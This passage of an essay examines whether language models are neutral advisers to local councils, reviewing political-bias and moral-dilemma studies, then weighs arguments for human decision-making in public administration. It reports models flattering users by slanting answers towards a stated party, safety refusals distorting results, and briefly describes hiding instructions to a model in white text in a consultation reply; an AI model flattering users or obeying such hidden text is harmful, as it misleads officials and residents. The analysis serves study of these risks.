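A library closure meets neither condition. A council may face one in a decade, each library is different, and a building that has been sold is hard to get back. An optimiser can still calculate the effect on travel times. Suppose closing library A would add 5 minutes to each trip for 2,000 users, and closing library B would add 25 minutes for 300. The total is 10,000 extra minutes for A and 7,500 for B, so a program that minimises total travel would close B, while one that protects the worst-affected users would close A. Councillors could use these figures to debate which rule to follow, and probably should.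 They would also hear from people who never borrow a book but want the library to stay because it is the last public building in the neighbourhood, and from others who would rather spend the money on home care.

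## Are language models neutral advisers to a council?

The councillors choosing between the two libraries would rely on an officer's report, a summary of the consultation and perhaps a briefing of their own, all of which language models can now help to write. The councillors would still decide, but a text that favoured one option could affect the result without anybody noticing.

### Briefings, reports and consultation replies

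Clark (2025), in *Smart Support for Councillors*, makes the case for AI briefing tools in New Zealand, where most councillors are part-time. A councillor in a major city may have 500 to 1,000 pages to review for each round of meetings, often in two or three days. A language model can shorten these papers, explain the jargon and suggest questions. Some councillors already use personal AI accounts to manage their workload, according to Sam Broughton, president of Local Government New Zealand, who wrote the foreword. A slanted briefing would mostly affect which questions a councillor asks. If a briefing on a library closure presents money as the main issue, the councillor may arrive with several questions about savings and none about how pensioners will get to another library.

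When an officer uses a model to draft a report, a slant in the model can change which options appear. If asked for ways to save £200,000 on libraries, a model might suggest closing one, shortening the opening hours of all of them or recruiting volunteers. It may leave out a rise in council tax, partly because of how the officer worded the request. Councillors are then unlikely to debate a tax rise, because nobody has costed it.

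When councils use AI in public consultations, some objections may not be counted. Dedema and Hagen (2025), in *AI-driven public consultation platforms*, interviewed developers of the GoVocal platform and staff in American local governments that use it. They found four uses of AI: reading scanned forms, moderating comments, translating, and "sensemaking" (finding patterns in what people wrote). Suppose 1,000 people reply to a plan to close a street to cars. Four hundred complain about parking in much the same words, and 12 explain, each differently, that nobody could collect a disabled relative at the door any more. A summary of the main themes might put those 12 under "parking", and the council would miss what may be the most serious objection. Moderation and translation affect the replies before they are grouped.

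Residents could also try to influence the summary. Engel warns that someone dealing with an authority can hide an instruction to the model from officials by writing it in white letters on a white background. The warning concerns decisions on individual cases, but the trick could work just as well in a consultation reply. Engel is less worried about invented facts when rules are being prepared, because a human supervisor is likely to spot them. A slanted selection is harder to spot, since every sentence in it may be true.

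### Where the leanings come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. Views that appear often in that text, or in well-written sources, influence its answers more than views that people mostly express in conversation. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored as economically left and socially libertarian on the Political Compass, an online political questionnaire. The paper suggests that the likely reason is the training data, which includes many Western and progressive sources.

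Developers then adjust the model using human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also decide how the model should behave and train it accordingly. Anthropic, an American company, describes both steps in general terms in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It pays crowd workers to choose between answers, among other tasks, and trains the model towards the values in a published document it calls Claude's constitution. The mix of training data is proprietary.

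Some of this training is explicitly political. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive ones. In its own app, Anthropic also gives the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before each conversation. But businesses that build products on Claude do not have to follow these standards. A briefing tool that a council buys from a supplier may therefore behave differently from the app a councillor uses at home, even if both use the same model.

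Developers also work under political pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI out of the US government, and Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's emphasis on neutrality with the Trump administration's campaign on the subject. Engel points out that businesses developed all the leading models, and that every serious competitor except the French company Mistral is American or Chinese. Outsiders don't know how far the American and Chinese governments have influenced the models' design. A municipality can amend its own parking ordinance at the next council meeting, but it can influence a model only by choosing a supplier and writing instructions. It therefore matters how well models follow instructions about values.

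### Engel's trolley experiment

Engel tested this on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the bystander version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a bridge into its path. In the triage version, five patients can live only at the expense of a sixth, who would otherwise survive. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences and will usually sacrifice one person to save five. Deontologists instead hold that some actions, including trading one life for others, are wrong whatever they achieve.

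Engel gave the three versions to four models, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and compared their answers with those of human participants in an earlier study. In the bystander version, the models agreed with one another and chose to intervene more often than people did. In the other two versions, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three were quite willing to. So an official who asked Claude for advice could have received a different moral view than a colleague who asked Gemini, and neither product has a label explaining this.

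The researchers then tried to steer the models by instructing them to reason deontologically, to decide on utilitarian grounds, or to balance the two. Gemini responded well and Mistral to some extent, but Llama hardly changed, and Claude was difficult to move towards a utilitarian decision. Engel concludes that realigning a model with the values of those it advises is possible in principle, but that legislators should not expect a model to be neutral when they use it to prepare new rules.

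*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), an earlier study by the same research group, also had mixed results. It presented 41 moral dilemmas to three OpenAI models that are now out of date, repeating each between 25 and 100 times. The models were generally much more utilitarian than people. GPT-4 practically ignored an instruction to reason deontologically, whereas o3-mini followed it but did not balance the two approaches. Engel and colleagues think democratically legitimate bodies, rather than model designers, should decide when a model departs from majority opinion. In some places the law has already made that decision. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to protect people in a building, so utilitarian advice on such a case would contradict the constitution.

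These results call for caution. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated a different trolley study and found that the wording explained much of its result. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person for five, but the question "Should I...?" had triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked whether the action was morally permissible, 99 per cent of the answers were utilitarian. A similar effect could partly explain Claude's hesitation in Engel's experiment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that nearly all of 22 models shifted their moral judgements when details of the situation changed, generally towards breaking a rule.

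The nearest a council comes to a trolley problem may be a flood wall that protects fifty homes but requires the demolition of one. Engel did not test such cases, and a model that would push someone off a bridge might still advise against a compulsory purchase. Studies of more ordinary dilemmas suggest that the problem is wider. The Decoder describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday ethical scenarios, such as a sales manager demanding confidential customer data. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost any request. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed. Political decisions are by definition those on which people disagree.

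### What the developers measured

Political bias is more relevant to a council's work than trolley problems are, and developers now test for it themselves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The scoring covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason.

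GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for political bias than OpenAI's previous models, GPT-4o and o3. Answers showed little or no bias when the questions were neutral, but a moderate amount when they were emotional. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Because that total includes answers about recipes and homework, a councillor can learn very little from it about answers to political questions.

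Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican policy. A model scores highly if it helps equally thoroughly with both. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, the scores for models from 2025 were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. In July it said Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8 on a wider group of tests that includes political bias.

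A model with a high score can still give one-sided answers. In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35 per cent of its answers and Opus 4.1 in 46 per cent. An officer who asks only for the case for closing a library may get a persuasive one, but someone would have to ask separately for the equally persuasive case against.

Both companies tested their own products, and each used one of its own models as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92 per cent of the individual pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human raters. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

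### What independent researchers measured

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three opinion questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The largest questionnaire had 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, so they could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57 to 63 per cent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

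They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions, adding a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume they are talking to someone on the left. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, without being told who that was, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Their explanation is plausible because most models guessed that a multiple-choice political question came from a researcher or pollster, but a model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it produced the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models lean left under the usual test conditions, but deny that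 this is a fixed property of the model.

The finding is awkward for councils on either interpretation. Human feedback tends to reward agreement, so a model may slant a briefing towards a councillor's party if the councillor mentions it. Two councillors on opposite sides could each ask for a neutral summary of the same report and become more certain of their existing views. Nobody in this experiment asked for a briefing, so the effect on briefings may be smaller, but councillors would be wise not to mention their party when requesting one.

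A Washington Post analysis from June 2026 also found a lean to the left. According to *דוח חדש* (2026), a report on the analysis by the Israeli outlet Walla, 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers presented positions associated with the left. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports that the six chatbots compared handled political questions very differently, and that some had a clearer slant than others.

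### Neutral compared with what?

How neutral a model appears depends on the test. Llama 4 Maverick was the closest to the centre on the Political Compass of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel examined, but it had by far the worst score for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. These results are compatible because picking moderate answers on a questionnaire is a different task from writing equally good essays for two parties. Studies also differ on whether liberal or conservative input affects models more. OpenAI found that emotional liberal questions drew its models away from objectivity more than emotional conservative ones did, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative user moved the answers about eight times as far as a progressive one.

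Even with the same questionnaire, small changes in set-up affect the results. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 set-ups, varying the instructions, the order of the options and the language (14 in all), among other things. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly influenced their positions. The language effect is a particular concern for a Dutch or Finnish municipality that relies on a test in English. A council can also download these models and run them on its own computers, and it would learn nothing about them from a developer's tests of its commercial chatbot.

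A slant is always a distance from something, and researchers choose different starting points.

| Test | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An answer that meets the standards in the company's own rules for its models |
| Anthropic | Equally thorough help for two opposing requests |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Answers as close to those of Republicans as to those of Democrats |
| Chatterjee | The middle of the Political Compass |

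Users' impressions are another possible standard. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral, and more users trusted the result. But an answer can seem neutral because it leaves out a fact that one side dislikes.

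Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test and OpenAI's both focus on American politics. The midpoint between Democrats and Republicans is not the midpoint of a Dutch municipal council, where a dozen parties may have seats. Many local disputes do not follow party lines, so a model that is balanced on gun control could still consistently favour cyclists over drivers.

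A council also has to decide what counts as neutral when a language model summarises a consultation. Suppose 700 of 1,000 replies oppose closing a street and 300 support it. A summary could give both sides equal space, but this would make the opposition look smaller than it was. Dividing the space 7 to 3 would treat the people who replied as representative of the town, although those who object to a plan are often more likely to write in. A third summary might give most space to arguments officers had not heard before. A reasonable person could call any of these neutral, so the council should tell both the model and the residents which one it wants.

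### A second opinion for part-time councillors

Officers' reports are not neutral either. Clark points out that staff decide when and how councillors receive information, which questions a report addresses and which options it evaluates. Staff also remain in their jobs when councillors lose elections. Giving every councillor a researcher would correct the imbalance, but most councils could not afford it. A language model costs much less, and it can compare a report with the council's earlier decisions or list the alternatives that other towns have tried. Clark wants councillors to keep the final decision and to have training, so they do not rely on the tool uncritically.

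This is the strongest argument for using language models in the top layer of local decision-making. The model can have a slant, as long as it differs from the officers'. Clark's paper comes from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank backed by chief executives of large companies, and it links weak scrutiny to unsustainable spending. But a councillor who thinks the town spends too little on its parks could use the same tool to question a proposed cut. The tool is least useful when it has only the officer's report to work from, because it cannot then find facts the officer left out.

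A councillor can also put the same question to several models. If each of three models has a 20 per cent chance of missing an important objection, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the models always miss the same objections, the figure remains 20 per cent. The figure for real models is probably somewhere in between. Engel notes that their developers are likely to have used similar training data, and in the bystander version all four models agreed with one another and differed from people. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

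Councils could test models for slant themselves. Anthropic has published its test for others to run, and a council could replace the American topics with its own. A clerk might ask the model for the best case for and against a new cycle lane, then repeat both requests as a shopkeeper and as a parent, and let councillors from different parties compare the results. This would take an afternoon and would show more about the tool the council uses than any score from a developer. The clerk would have to repeat the test after each model update.

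Even when every party accepts a model's summary as fair, the council still has to decide. In the library example, a model could report the extra travel time from each closure and what both groups of users had written to the council. A recommendation to close one of the libraries would also depend on whether total travel time matters more than the effect on the worst-affected users. Anthropic trains its models not to offer opinions on controversial political questions, so a councillor who wants a recommendation may have to supply that judgement. If the model makes a recommendation without it, the judgement comes from the model's training, which the town's residents have not voted on.

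## Why is a human said to make a decision legitimate?

Many people who are happy for an algorithm to calculate, sort and recommend still insist that a person must decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes an emerging legal claim of this kind and notes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. It is hard to define partly because people have at least six different reasons for wanting a human. Some of these reasons require a person to consider every case, while others require only that a person be in charge somewhere in the system.

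An invented case helps to separate these reasons. A woman applies for social housing in a town where she has lived for 12 years, apart from eight months in another city nursing her mother. The town accepts only applicants who have lived there for five years without a break. The program that checks applications counts only the 14 months since she came back and refuses her. The council's policy lets officers make exceptions in special circumstances, but the program has no field for them. The officer who signed her refusal letter signs about 200 such letters a week and never opened her file.

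The six arguments concern normative legitimacy, which here means the right to refuse her, rather than how she feels about the refusal. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against confusing that right with the quality of the decision. Being much better with money than a friend, and having the friend's interests at heart, does not entitle you to run their bank account. Similarly, a fair and accurate program may still lack the right to decide.

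In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2020) argue that American agencies have their powers because of their expertise and ability to adapt, and that an agency gives up these qualities when it automates its decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that expertise affects how well someone uses a power, not who is entitled to it. They think other scholars, including Calo and Citron, overlook this distinction. But the two questions are connected. If a council delegated housing decisions to its officers because they know about housing, that did not authorise them to pass those decisions to a software supplier.

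### A chain from the voters to the official

German constitutional law has an unusually exact version of the argument from authorisation. As Engel explains, an act of government should ideally have both substantive and personal legitimacy, and both must come from the people. For substantive legitimacy, the act must rest on a decision of the legislature, and a statute must explicitly authorise any interference with freedom or property. For personal legitimacy, the official's appointment must have been approved by a government that parliament put in place. The jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who sat on Germany's Constitutional Court, described this as an unbroken chain of legitimation.

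In a municipality, the chain is shorter. Residents elect a council, which adopts the five-year rule, and a mayor, whose administration employs the housing officer. The program's decisions can follow the council's rule, but nobody can appoint a program to public office. On a strict reading, a person must therefore make each decision.

That reading is probably too strict. Engel notes that German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public powers if there is a special justification, such as superior expertise. Traffic lights also replaced police officers at junctions long ago. Drivers have to obey them, and nobody objects that the lights hold no public office, because a properly appointed official decided to install them and can switch them off. A simple program could be legitimate in the same way if a head of housing decided to use it and could switch it off.

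The chain of authorisation breaks when someone outside it makes a choice that matters. Suppose the council never defined "a break", and a programmer at the supplier decided that any absence of more than 90 days would restart the count. The applicant would then have lost her place on the list because of a choice made by someone who holds no public office. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, proposes an audit trail to expose such gaps. For any decision, it should be possible to show who made it and who authorised them, all the way back to the people.

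Furendal, in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, expects such gaps to be common, because a few multinational companies will probably develop most systems for a world market and public bodies will then use them under very different local rules. Furendal suggests software with fixed rules may be enough for routine, low-stakes decisions. Decisions that involve value judgements cannot be left entirely to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy.

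Stone and Mittelstadt also favour democratic authorisation, but for the system as a whole. They are concerned that power places some people above others, and they argue that giving every citizen equal influence over who holds power, and within what limits, restores some equality. This does not require a vote on every case. Parliaments authorise insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate, but do not set individual premiums. Similarly, elected bodies could set guidelines for an automated system and leave the technical decisions to experts.

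The comparison with insurance makes this look easier than it is. In Amsterdam's Smart Check, the supposedly technical decisions included how many wrongful investigations to accept, and Stone and Mittelstadt themselves count acceptable levels of bias and risk among questions on which reasonable people disagree. A council would have to answer at least the most important of these questions in its guidelines. It also could not rely on the woman ticking a box on the application form to agree to an automated decision. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that consent must be informed and voluntary, and someone who cannot afford private rent has no real alternative.

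### Someone to answer for a mistake

In *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, the political scientist Eva Erman asks who should answer for an AI system's wrong decision. She concludes that there must be "a human somewhere in the chain" whom others can hold to account.

Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a council or a court, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A language model could produce an explanation on request, but it has no job or reputation to lose. If no person faces consequences for a mistake, nobody has much reason to prevent the next one.

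Accountability does not require a person to decide each case. An alderman can answer for thousands of decisions made by other people, and could answer for a program's decisions too. In the housing case, the best person to hold to account is whoever accepted the 90-day setting and could have it changed, rather than the officer who signed the letter, who may never have heard of the setting.

Putting a person into every case can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for failures they could hardly control. With 200 letters a week, the housing officer would have at most 12 minutes for each in a 40-hour week with no other duties. Disciplining the officer for a wrong refusal would satisfy the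 demand for someone to blame but leave the program unchanged.

Erman adds a working hypothesis that different types of decision may have to meet different standards. Erman describes a sliding scale from legislation through policy-making to administrative decisions, for which public bodies already use AI, and finds it very hard to see how AI could legislate in a democratically legitimate way.

### A case that does not fit the rule

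Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and that some cases will not fit any general statement. His remedy was equity, which meant deciding such a case as the lawmaker would have if present. Many arguments for human involvement still rest on this idea. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes it as the view that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals and to have each case assessed.

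Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and defines it strictly as judging each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully achieve this. A trained model cannot, because it learns from other people's cases. A written rule cannot either, because its drafters have to list the relevant facts in advance. The council could add a field for nursing a relative, which would help this applicant but not a man whose house burned down and who slept at a cousin's flat just outside the town boundary.

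The argument from individual justice differs from the claim that people make fewer mistakes. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom deserve an exception. Without any review, there are 20 mistakes. If officers review every refusal, grant 15 of the 20 deserved exceptions and also grant 40 undeserved ones, there are 45 mistakes, and 40 people have moved ahead of others with a better claim. Someone who cares only about accuracy would end the review. A defender of individual justice could reply that the town owed each applicant a proper look at their circumstances, though the families who lost their places in the queue might disagree.

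The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a more basic objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that judgements that seem to be about one individual also depend on generalisations. An officer who accepts nursing a dying mother as a good reason for leaving town is drawing on what people generally owe their parents. The officer also has to compare the case with earlier ones, or two carers might receive different answers. Schauer's objection is convincing against the strict definition, but it does not refute Meehl's more modest point about the broken leg, that a person can recognise a decisive fact that is missing from the form.

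But language models can now do some of this too. If the applicant attached a letter about her mother, a model could read it and flag that she may qualify for an exception. The case for a human then depends less on who can notice the fact than on who has the right to decide whether it should count, which is again a question of authorisation.

The rule must also allow exceptions. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, explains that where regulations oblige an office to consider individual circumstances, it cannot leave the decision to a system that cannot deviate from its guidelines. The study is based on interviews with 43 people in and around Danish public administration. The town's policy on special circumstances might well create such an obligation. Without that policy, even a conscientious officer could only sympathise with the applicant and tell the council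 that its rule was producing bad results.

Binns also cautions that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that officials may apply their judgement unevenly. With Haarlem's visitor parking permits, for example, only people who know how to object receive individual justice.

### Reasons that the public can check

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that a government must treat people as equals and that they must be able to see that it does. This suggests that a housing office should give a reason that connects the council's rules with the facts of the case, and make that reason available to the applicant and others with a stake in the case.

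A coded rule can easily meet this standard. "You need 60 months and have 14" is a reason anyone can check. A trained model might give the applicant a low priority because people with similar records seldom kept their tenancies. That reason depends on how other people behaved and has little to do with any rule the council adopted. An officer who relies on a bad feeling about the applicant gives no better reason. The argument from public reasons therefore supports the coded rule over both the opaque model and the officer's intuition.

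Lazar gives this argument its fullest form. Besides having good aims, those who use power must follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, and the public must be able to establish both. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. The constable was appointed, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey and concludes that the town has failed to create any authority.

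On this view, the council owes explanations mainly to the political community, and to the applicant as one of its members. It must be able to explain any decision on request, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it does not have to explain every decision in advance. Lazar would also want to know which data the system used and whether a trivial change to those data would have reversed the result.

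Such explanations can reveal serious faults. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent debt notices to thousands of people who had received benefits. A class action against the government revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

Pamuk, a political theorist, also thinks that explanations should serve the public. One popular method is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result. The housing applicant might learn that she would have been accepted if she had not left town. This is true, but it doesn't help her now, and it leaves the five-year rule unquestioned. Pamuk argues that both counterfactual explanations and publication of the system's workings leave citizens dependent on experts and officials. Citizens need information about the system as a whole, including the values behind it, in a form they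 can understand. In the housing case, they might need to know how many people the five-year rule excludes, who they are, and why the council chose five years over two.

None of this requires a person to be involved in each case, but people do have to write the reasons and defend them in public. Not everyone will accept those reasons. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the philosopher John Rawls meant the requirement of public reasons to apply to constitutional fundamentals, such as basic liberties, where agreement is easier to reach. Someone who thinks housing need matters more than length of residence may understand the five-year rule and still reject it. If the rule binds that person, it is because an elected council voted for it.

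### Danaher's "threat of algocracy"

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) contains the best-known argument about opacity. Algocracy here means a system in which algorithms organise the information for public decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. An office can be an algocracy even if a person is involved in its decisions.

Danaher builds on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If we judge procedures by their results, and some people know better than others how to achieve good results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion, partly because the experts may be unable to justify their decisions in terms that everyone else can assess. Danaher thinks the same can happen when governments defer to algorithms because they perform better. The argument has two premises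 and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may lie next to a kettle. Workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything without the system's directions. Public decision-making could reach the same condition through a series of useful improvements.

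Danaher defends the first premise by arguing that people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If a government treats them as moral equals, they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions about them, though not every line of code. One reply to the second premise is that a council could choose understandable software. Danaher lists three obstacles to this: commercial and official secrecy, the difficulty of interpreting machine learning, and the building of new algorithms on older ones. These obstacles are real for a risk model but much smaller for a residence check, which a council could commission with publicly available code.

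Danaher doubts that human review would remove the threat. A reviewer may understand the system no better than the applicant does. If understanding it takes special training, citizens and courts will depend on the people who have that training, and epistocracy will replace algocracy. Danaher also considers giving citizens their own AI assistants, but objects that most people could not build an assistant themselves and would end up deferring to it. The idea is closer to reality than it was in 2016, because a refused applicant can now paste her letter into a chatbot and ask what the rule means. That helps if the council has published the rule, but the chatbot cannot explain a 90-day setting that exists only in the supplier's code.

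Despite the threat, Danaher would not dismantle these systems. They can catch tax evaders an understaffed agency would miss, and may be less biased than officials, so the loss of understanding has to be weighed against these gains.

One reply is that the first premise demands too much. Few residents could explain how their council calculates its grants to schools or awards points for social housing. If public understanding were necessary, much of government would have been illegitimate before computers. A more plausible, weaker premise is that a procedure's legitimacy is reduced when people cannot understand it, and the government has to show that the benefits outweigh this. Lazar likewise treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. The weaker premise gives a council a reason to prefer software that people can understand, but does not rule out other software.

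Another reply is that human officials are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 article whether we apply a double standard to algorithms. In a 2010 review of sentencing research, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer found that the reasons judges give are an unreliable guide to what influenced them. In one study of bail decisions, judges mentioned many considerations, including a defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. It would be unfair to compare a real algorithm with an ideal official who always knows and reports their own reasons. If an opaque tool makes a real official more accurate, the public may lose very little transparency by accepting it.

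Lazar answers that the public needs to know what evidence the office used, which rule it applied, whether it treated similar cases alike and whether the decision-maker had authority, but does not need access to an official's private thoughts. Officials can provide this information without analysing their own motives, and people can design algorithms to provide it too. This seems right. The comparison with human minds undermines the demand to see inside a model, but not the demand for a public rule and a record of how the office applied it. The appeal to accuracy also cannot help justify the five-year rule itself, because there is no ground truth to check the rule against.

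Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that opponents of rule by algorithm need a new argument. This may be correct for a state governed by an algorithm, but when a council uses housing software, its councillors and officials still have all their obligations to the applicant.

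### Judged by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on grounds of democratic equality, an argument meant to hold even if machines became better at deciding. They argue that those who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves, so that the two sides could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think "that could have been me". A computer cannot be put on trial, however accurate its verdicts are, so they conclude that courts will not be ready for robot judges until they also have robot defendants.

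This argument requires a person to judge each case. It does not depend on results, so anyone who accepts it must be prepared to accept some additional mistakes for the sake of equality.

Some argue that a human decision is legitimate because the person making it could one day be in the other person's place. This argument is harder to apply to a housing office than to a jury. Courts draw jurors from the community for a single trial, whereas a housing officer has a permanent job and may own a house. The officer could lose both and apply for a flat under the same rule, but for many officers this is unlikely. A criminal conviction also expresses the community's condemnation, which a refusal of housing does not. The argument is stronger when a city investigates someone for welfare fraud. Even then, officials may find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of people who resemble them, which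 can make them less impartial.

Some role reversal is possible between the people who make a rule and the people it applies to. The councillors who voted for the five-year requirement live in the town, so it could one day count against them or their children, whereas it will never affect an engineer at a foreign supplier. But this does not give the applicant the kind of judge Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have in mind, one who can see themselves in her position while deciding her case.

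### A chance to speak and be answered

Danaher summarises a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz (2014) for what they call procedural data due process. Under this proposal, people should know when a predictive system has singled them out, have a fair hearing where they can examine the evidence and the system's logic, and be able to appeal to an impartial adjudicator, such as a court.

A hearing lets the applicant tell the housing office things it would not otherwise know, such as the facts about her mother. It also treats the applicant as someone with a view of her own, to whom the office owes a reply. Roehl notes that some scholars see good administration as a way to reduce the imbalance of power between a public body and the people it deals with. A right to respond reduces that imbalance directly.

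The form of the hearing matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare recipients in New York City, the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could stop someone's payments. It considered written submissions unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. An online form with a comment box has the same weakness.

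A chatbot could take the applicant's statement at midnight in her own language, ask when her mother fell ill, and respond to each point she made. This may well be a better way to gather information than a telephone queue. But it is a hearing only if what she says can change the result. In the example, that requires an officer, because the council gave its officers the power to grant exceptions. The council could give that power to a program instead, and then only the second purpose would favour a human. People will disagree about whether software can show a person respect by answering her. In either case, an officer has to hear only the applicants who ask, provided that the council tells everyone they can ask.

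### What a signature adds

The officer's signature means that a human is involved in the applicant's case, at least formally. How much this achieves depends on the reason for wanting a human involved.

| Argument | Where it needs a person | What the signature achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | In charge of the system; on a strict reading, in every case | It completes the chain of appointments but does not authorise the 90-day setting |
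| Accountability | Wherever someone can explain and correct the system | It supplies a name, probably the wrong one |
| Individual justice | In any case where an unlisted fact may matter | Nothing, because nobody looked for such a fact |
| Public reasons | Where people write and defend the rules | Nothing, because the reason would be the same without it |
| Role reversal | In every case | Nothing, because the officer could be judged but has not judged |
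| A hearing | In every case where the applicant asks for one | Nothing, unless the officer will listen and can change the result |

A signature could satisfy the argument from authorisation if the council itself had defined a break in residence. It does little to satisfy the arguments in the other rows, and it may do harm, because the applicant will reasonably assume that the officer considered her circumstances and found them insufficient, and so she may not object. An unsigned letter would be more useful to her if it said that a program had refused the application, stated the rule and the 14 months, and gave the telephone number of an officer who could make an exception.

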